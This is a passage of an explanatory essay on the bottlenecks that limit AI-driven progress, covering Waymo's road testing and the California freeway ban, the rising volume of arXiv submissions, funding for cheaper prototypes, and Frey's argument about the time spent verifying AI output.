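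These are the company's own figures, but independent research supports the general result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police.

Testing took so many miles because serious crashes are rare. According to Waymo, human drivers in the cities where it operates have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. If crashes happen at random, a new driving system would have to cover about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than those drivers. A fleet of 500 cars driving 200 miles a day each would need almost five months, while 5,000 cars would need two weeks. A company can therefore speed up road tests by adding cars, but following 5,000 patients for one year doesn't show how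 a drug will affect them in the fifth.

More miles may still not give a clear answer. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Fortune that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove. Faster AI progress could make this worse, because a company that released a much better driving system every month might replace each version before anyone had enough data to judge it.

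Approval in one setting may also be weak evidence that a system is safe in another. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

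Similar incidents had led to a pause in May. Waymo made changes and began gradually resuming the rides in late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. The company told Fortune that the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. California will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

The ban is good evidence that even a system with a strong average record needs testing in unusual situations. It is weaker evidence that regulators are too cautious, because California let the city service continue and acted only after the first fix failed. Better AI could help by simulating thousands of construction sites, but someone would still have to check that the simulations resembled real sites.

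### More papers for the same readers

A discovery that passes its tests still has to reach the people who could use it, and AI may be making that harder. Scientists post new papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before journals review them. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv's monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363. The latest month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

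On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers, and about 21,000 people submitting two each could have accounted for all of October's papers. The blogger telescoper (2026) also expected large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit.

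Making papers easier to produce can make readers' attention scarcer, even if the new papers are as good as the old ones. Suppose a field's readers can study 1,000 papers a month, a tenth of all papers are valuable, and nobody can tell which without reading them. When the field produces 2,000 papers a month, readers study half and find 100 of the 200 valuable ones. If AI doubles output to 4,000 by adding equally good papers, readers study a quarter and still find 100 of the 400 valuable ones, so the extra research has helped no one. If the added papers are all worthless, readers find only 50 valuable ones.

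Papers have also become harder to screen. Readers could once easily put aside a clumsy one, but Singh (2025) argues that polished presentation no longer signals quality as it used to, now that language models can produce it. Even before the recent surge, Chu and Evans found that overwhelmed readers in large fields tended to fall back on well-known papers.

AI reviewers could relieve the shortage by choosing what people read. Suppose that, in the field with 4,000 papers, an AI recommends 90% of the 400 valuable ones.

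| Share of the other 3,600 papers that the AI also recommends | Papers recommended | Valuable papers that readers find |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 720 | 360 |
| 50% | 2,160 | about 167 |
| No AI reviewer | none | 100 |

Even a rather poor AI reviewer helps readers find valuable papers, and a good one more than triples the number they find. But authors could use the same AI to revise a weak paper until it passed, which would raise the share of bad recommendations again. An AI reviewer might also be worst at recognizing the unusual ideas that readers most need help finding.

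The company that He and colleagues studied handed much of its code review to AI without a rise in reversals, which is some evidence that AI can take over review. But bad code often fails soon after release, while a mistaken paper can mislead people for years.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's submission limit makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. She thinks AI tools and automated laboratories can take a scientist from one question to the next in days instead of months. Under the limit, such a scientist would need five months to submit ten finished papers. But if the limit were removed, the papers would wait for readers instead of moderators. A lasting solution needs a way to judge papers that takes less human time, so AI review matters more than the exact limit.

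### Who pays for the next experiment

AI has clearly made some experiments cheaper. The surge in new App Store apps that Demirer and colleagues recorded is good evidence that people are trying more software ideas, but not that they are starting more companies, because one developer can release ten apps.

For cheap software, AI may remove the funding stage. A founder who once needed $50,000 to build a first version might now build it alone over a few weekends, without having to persuade an investor. The delay then comes later, when the founder has to find customers.

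Cheaper prototypes can increase the competition for funding when products are expensive to develop. Suppose a prototype costs $100,000, one in 20 succeeds, and each success needs another $5 million to become a product. An investor with $10 million for prototypes can try 100 ideas and will need $25 million for the five successes. If AI cuts the cost of a prototype to $10,000, the same budget pays for 1,000 prototypes, but the 50 successes will need $250 million. Unless investors find the extra money, most of the successful prototypes will not become products.

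Venture capital partners, grant committees and company managers still decide which ideas to back. AI can read the applications they receive, and it might not need to be very good to choose better than they do. Even the partners at the successful venture firm in Kerr and colleagues' study could barely predict which of the startups they funded would do best. But a startup can take many years to succeed or fail, so investors will learn slowly whether an AI does choose better. They can test it on old deals, as long as the model hasn't learned from its training data which startups succeeded.

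AI could raise the number of early experiments much faster than the number of finished products. The gap should be smallest in software and largest in fields such as medicine and energy, where the later stages require trials or factories.

### Frey's verification tax

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey thinks AI creates its own bottleneck. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) argues that computers mostly made it faster to calculate and find information, and people could usually rely on the results. A spreadsheet can spread a wrong number, but its arithmetic is reliable. AI produces work that looks finished but may be wrong in ways that are hard to notice, so whoever is responsible for the work has to check it. Frey calls the time this takes a "verification tax".

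In his most striking example, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, filed an emergency motion containing made-up citations and other AI errors. The firm's own reviewers missed the errors, and the opposing lawyers found them.

Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a brief, and AI can draft it in minutes. If checking the draft takes four hours, the lawyer works about two and a half times as fast, but if it takes twelve, using AI is slower than writing the brief unaided. A model that drafts faster would save only minutes, so further gains have to come from faster checking or drafts with fewer errors.

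Errors have to become very rare before a lawyer can stop checking an AI's work. If a brief has 40 citations and the AI gets 1% of them wrong, there is a 33% chance that at least one is wrong. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is still about 4%, which many firms would consider too high for a court filing.

Frey cites two studies to show that the tax varies by task. An AI assistant made customer support workers about 14% more productive on average, in a job where questions are standard and answers are easy to judge. In a METR trial, experienced programmers working on software they knew well were about 19% slower with AI, partly because they spent time reviewing and correcting its code. That trial used tools from early 2025. The tax has since fallen quickly, at least in programming, where He and colleagues later found that AI raised programmers' output by about half.

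This weakens Frey's prediction that AI will do well to match even the short productivity boom that computers brought. He assumes that people will still do most of the checking. But machines can check work against an exact standard, as Lean does, and AI code review suggests that they can sometimes do it without one. His argument is stronger in law, medicine and finance, where mistakes have serious consequences and someone must be held responsible for them. Frey thinks these fields need better records of where AI's claims come from and clear rules on how carefully people must check them, and he expects courts, insurers and regulators to develop these more slowly than companies release models.

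Frey also warns that firms may train too few junior lawyers and analysts to replace the experts who check AI's work, the same problem audit firms would face with their partners. If that happens and AI still can't check its own work when today's experts retire, checking will be a tighter bottleneck than it is now.

So far, AI has shortened delays most where a machine can check the work, and least where people have to wait for something to happen in the world.

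| Stage | Cause of the delay | Does AI shorten it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a proof | Few experts have time to read it | Yes, from years to a day if the proof is in Lean | Strong: the Riemann hypothesis |
| Testing a drug | Patients take time to respond, and rare harms need many patients | Partly, unless an early sign can replace years of follow-up | Mostly theoretical |
| Approving a drug | Regulators have limited staff and good reasons for caution | Only as far as regulators allow | Indirect: COVID-19 vaccines showed that approval can be fast without AI |
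| Testing a driverless car | Serious crashes and unusual situations are rare | Partly, and larger fleets also help | Strong on city streets, where Waymo has most of its data; the November ban shows the limits on freeways |
| Getting research read | Readers and moderators have limited time | Not yet, and it may be adding to the delay | Good on the number of papers, weak on whether AI reviewers can help |
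| Funding a project | Investors have limited money and judge new ideas poorly | Yes for cheap software, much less for projects that need trials or factories | Moderate: many more apps, but no clear evidence of more firms |
| Checking office work | Someone is responsible for mistakes | Yes where errors are cheap to find | Mixed: the studies Frey cites point in opposite directions, and the negative one is out of date |
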